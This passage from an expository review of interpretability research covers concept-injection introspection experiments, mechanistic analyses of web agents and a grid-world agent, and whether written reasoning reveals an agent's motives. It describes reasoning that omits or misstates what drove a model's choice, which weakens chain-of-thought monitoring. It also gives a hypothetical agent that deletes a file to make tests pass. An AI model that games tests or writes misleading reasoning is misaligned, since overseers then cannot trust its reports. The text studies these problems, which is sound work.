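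When a model detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its most common guess was "apple". "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's specific wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses were generally everyday, concrete and pleasant words, with no apparent connection to the injected concept. If the models had partly recognised the concept, we might expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

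A network can detect a change without identifying what has changed. Suppose two units are normally at (0, 0), injecting "bread" moves them to (3, 4), and injecting "poetry" moves them to (−4, 3). Another unit computes their distance from normal, √(x² + y²), which is 5 in both cases. If the model answers "yes" whenever the distance exceeds 2, it detects both injections. But it cannot identify the injected concept from the distance alone, because that information is in the direction of the change.

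A model can also name the injected concept without detecting the injection. The injected "bread" direction may make the word "bread" more likely, so the model outputs it when guessing. To separate this effect from detection, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen's detection rate changed little, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection had been at a middle or late layer. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. Both results suggest that many correct names came from the injection's continuing effect on the output, rather than from the model identifying the concept when it detected the injection.

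Lederman and Mahowald argued in an earlier version of their paper that the models had direct access to their states, partly because the models reported injections in themselves more often than in another model. They have since lost confidence in this argument. The question about another model used a longer prompt, and when they asked a model about itself with a similarly long prompt, its detection rate was also low.

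### A mechanism for detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this behaviour inside Gemma3-27B. It found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. Soon after the injection, "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

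This explains how detection can depend on the concept without revealing which concept it was. Of the 500 concepts tested, the model detected 242 at least 32% of the time and the rest less often. Some directions apparently activate the evidence carriers better than others. But by the time the signal reaches the gates, most of the information about which concept caused it may be gone.

The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that some injections just push the model towards "yes". If a single weighted sum of the activations determined the answer, and adding a direction raised that sum, subtracting the direction would lower it, so at most one of the two could lead to a "yes". But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the difference between the two concepts' directions was added and when it was subtracted. A single "yes" direction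 cannot explain this, although it may contribute to the effect.

Whether a model can do this depends heavily on its training. The base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, began to distinguish the two cases reliably only after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on example answers alone had not been enough.

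Training can also suppress the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. It both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, compared with 4.6% before. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that nothing unusual is happening inside it. Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that even when Qwen and Llama denied detecting an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without one.

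The results are less informative about whether models can report plans they have formed themselves. A variant of the rabbit experiment could test this. A researcher could replace the planned word "rabbit" with "green" at the newline, then ask the model to write "1" if the word it plans to end the line with is an animal and "2" if it is a colour. Asking for the word itself would not be enough, because the injection might simply make the model more likely to say "green". If the answer changed from "1" to "2", and the model then wrote a line ending in "green", that would be fairly good evidence that the report depended on the plan.

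## Language-model agents that act over many steps

A couplet is finished in two lines, and nothing outside the model changes while it writes. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and each step can change what it sees next. The simplest harness (the program around the model) adds each action a(t) and the resulting observation o(t+1) to the context c(t):

c(t+1) = c(t) + a(t) + o(t+1)

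Here "+" means joining pieces of text. Other harnesses also shorten old parts of the context, or let the model save notes to a file and read them later. The agent's memories are therefore text, which researchers can read without a probe. They still need the activations to find out what the model does with that text. Van Duijn and colleagues report that evidence from activations is mostly absent for language-model agents as they act.

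### Why long runs are hard to interpret

Activation patching requires two runs that differ in one known respect, such as Leela's runs on a chess position with and without a pawn. Web agents' runs rarely come in such pairs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

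To create matched pairs, the researchers took steps where the model had chosen a valid action and removed that action from the list. The model then invented an action in only 38% of cases and chose another valid one in the rest. The two runs in each pair also led to such different pages that they were no longer comparable after one step.

Patching is still possible within one step, but the growing context makes the results harder to interpret. When Aghzal and colleagues disrupted the action list with random noise, the effect depended on the agent's history. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from the record of its past actions. Researchers who tested only the list would miss this second source of information.

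The researchers also found no small part of the network responsible for the invented actions. Their best adjustment of attention heads and feed-forward layers corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

A linear probe did better, predicting with an AUC of 0.80 whether the next action would be invented, before the model had written anything. Aghzal and colleagues take this to suggest that the model has already committed to its choice. But the prompt contains both the task and the list of actions, so the probe may only have detected pages where the obvious action is missing.

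Steering the model along a probe's direction, at the point where it starts to specify the page element, gave stronger evidence. This corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, but it lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list from JSON to a numbered list. The direction therefore influences the choice, but it is partly specific to the prompt's format.

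An error can also begin many steps before it shows. Suppose an agent reads "5/12" as 12 May instead of 5 December, writes the wrong date in its notes, and finds twenty steps later that there are no seats. Its activations at that point may explain why it reports no seats, which is correct for the date in its notes. The mistake happened earlier, when the agent misread the date. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, call this a trajectory-level failure, as opposed to a surface-level failure such as a malformed command.

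A researcher could locate the mistake by restarting the run several times from each step. If the agent succeeds in 80% of restarts from step 2 but only 10% from step 4, the researcher should examine what happened between those steps. This method requires an environment that can be reset, and live websites usually can't be.

The environment also affects the outcome. An agent may click "buy" after exactly the same computation in two runs, but fail in the second because the item has sold out. Comparing the activations from the two runs would not reveal why.

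### Notes outside the network

An agent in a maze might write "the exit is behind the blue door" in a file, then read the note two hundred steps later and head for the blue door. The network need not have kept this information in between. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent can keep a map, a set of notes or even a program that simulates its environment outside the model. In their view, the world model then belongs to the system rather than to the language model, and researchers can inspect it directly.

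This follows an argument that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, who looks up a museum's address in a notebook, whereas someone else would remember it. If he consults the notebook reliably, they argued, it is part of his memory. By the same reasoning, we should ascribe the belief about the exit to the whole system of model, harness and files. The note also seems to meet Harding's criteria for a representation, including the requirement that it can be wrong. If someone changed "blue" to "red", we would expect the agent to go to the red door.

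The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can influence a cognitive process without being part of it. A driver relies on road signs, but the signs are not part of her mind. Adams and Aizawa also hold that cognitive states have meaning in their own right, whereas a written note has meaning only by convention. In the maze, the note has no effect until the network interprets it, and most interpretability researchers want to explain how the network does this.

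Both sides would expect the altered note to send the agent to the red door, so this experiment cannot settle their dispute. But it shows why researchers who make a cognitive claim should say which system they mean. If an agent finds its way with its notes and gets lost without them, the whole system, including the notes, has a usable map, but the network alone may not. A researcher who probed only the activations might conclude that there was no map, and one who watched only the behaviour might think the network contained it.

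### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B avoids most of these obstacles because its task is small. The model sees the entire current grid at every step, so it does not need to remember earlier moves. The researchers first revealed the grid only as the model explored it, but the model often retraced its steps or walked towards known dead ends, as did the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. The main results therefore concern a series of separate decisions that require little memory or exploration.

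On 300 grids, they compared each move with the shortest routes to the goal, calculated with a standard search algorithm. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. We would expect this from an agent that pursues the goal with limited ability, but many other processes also do worse on harder problems.

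The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes preserve the length of the shortest route, and none significantly affected performance. This is good evidence against a strong preference for one direction or corner, such as the preference Mini and colleagues found in their cheese-seeking agent.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In a third set, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind this difference could easily be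 due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt explained in detail how to use keys and doors, even when there was no door, so the instructions may have contributed to the bias.

Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model started writing its reasoning. A probe took these activations and a cell's coordinates, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or outside the grid. In 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. The neural network's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two cells off, but it was less reliable about walls. Because it is nonlinear, it may do some of the computation itself. The researchers do not report a comparison with an untrained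 model or with a probe on the printed grid, so it is unclear how much of the map comes from what the model learned.

### Do the decoded beliefs explain the mistakes?

An agent with a false belief can make a mistake while still pursuing its goal. Suppose the goal is to the agent's right, but the decoded map places it directly above. A step up is then wrong in the true grid but right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues calculated how often this happened:

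| Grids | Moves optimal in the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Mazes without loops | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that inaccurate beliefs, not a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of its failures. But some of these matches would occur by chance, since two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal lies diagonally across open space.

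The decoded map was also no better than the true grid at accounting for the agent's moves at any grid size. The paper also reports the reverse rate: in 7-by-7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the true grid. Together, the rates imply that out of 1,000 moves in these grids, roughly 86 were optimal only in the true grid and 13 only on the decoded map. In 15-by-15 grids, both numbers were around 130. If the agent had acted on the decoded map, we would expect its moves to fit the map more often than the true grid when the two disagreed.

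Part of the explanation may be that the probe made errors the agent did not. Arghal and colleagues note that choosing one position each for the agent and the goal ignores the uncertainty in the decoded map. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions presumably makes more moves count as optimal. A fairer comparison would allow the same number of positions around the true ones.

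They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline because agents often continue in the same direction. If this agent had a 60% chance of doing so at each step, a decoder that only repeated its first prediction would get all five right about 5% of the time. The improvement after reasoning is unsurprising, since by then the model has practically settled on its next move in writing.

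All the results on decoded maps and moves are correlational. The key experiments are causal, but they show only that an object in the grid affects behaviour, not which internal state is responsible. The patching experiments give causal evidence about activations. The agent's choice changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, and patching a single layer had no effect in 456 runs. Those runs included patches at the tokens for the altered cells, but they covered only three layers, and other layers may carry the same information. In 144 control runs where the move should have stayed the same, it did, so patching did not just disrupt the model. The model therefore uses information about the grid, but not necessarily the decoded map.

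### Written reasoning as evidence about motives

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A model's later explanation of its behaviour may have little connection to what caused it, but reasoning written beforehand is part of the context from which the model computes its action. If an agent writes "the tests will fail unless I delete this file" and then deletes the file, the obvious interpretation is that it did so to make the tests pass. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributed a motive to a group of OpenAI's agents. Its main evidence was transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and the messages and files they had shared, rather than recordings of activations.

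An agent's written reasoning is evidence, but it may not reflect the computation behind the agent's action. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, with answers decoded from their activations. They also made the models answer early, and used a monitor to infer the answer from the text alone. On easier questions that mainly required recall, they could decode the final answer from the activations long before the monitor could identify it. The models had apparently settled on an answer but kept writing as if they were still working it out.

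On difficult science questions with several steps, the text more closely followed the answer the probe could decode. This makes sense because a model that cannot solve a problem in one pass through its layers can store intermediate results in the text. The model backtracked or had sudden insights almost only in responses where the probe showed a large change in the expected answer. Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to stop the reasoning, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

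These results suggest that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem, but they come from exam questions, and it is uncertain how far they apply to agents' actions. Even when a model decides early, the text it writes afterwards can be true, because the model may have reached its answer for the reasons it gives. Probes for motives are also harder to train than probes for answers, because the model eventually gives its answer but nobody has an independent record of its motives.

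A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its choice. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave older models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. The researchers could detect this influence because they had introduced it.

The same approach could test a suspected motive. In the example of the deleted file, a researcher could arrange for the tests to pass whether or not the file is there, and make this clear to the agent. If the agent still deletes the file, the motive it wrote down was probably not the whole explanation. The researcher could also remove the sentence about the tests from the reasoning and let the agent continue. If it leaves the file alone, the sentence probably contributed to the action. If it still deletes the file, the motive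 may still be correct, because the agent could infer what the sentence said from the rest of its context.
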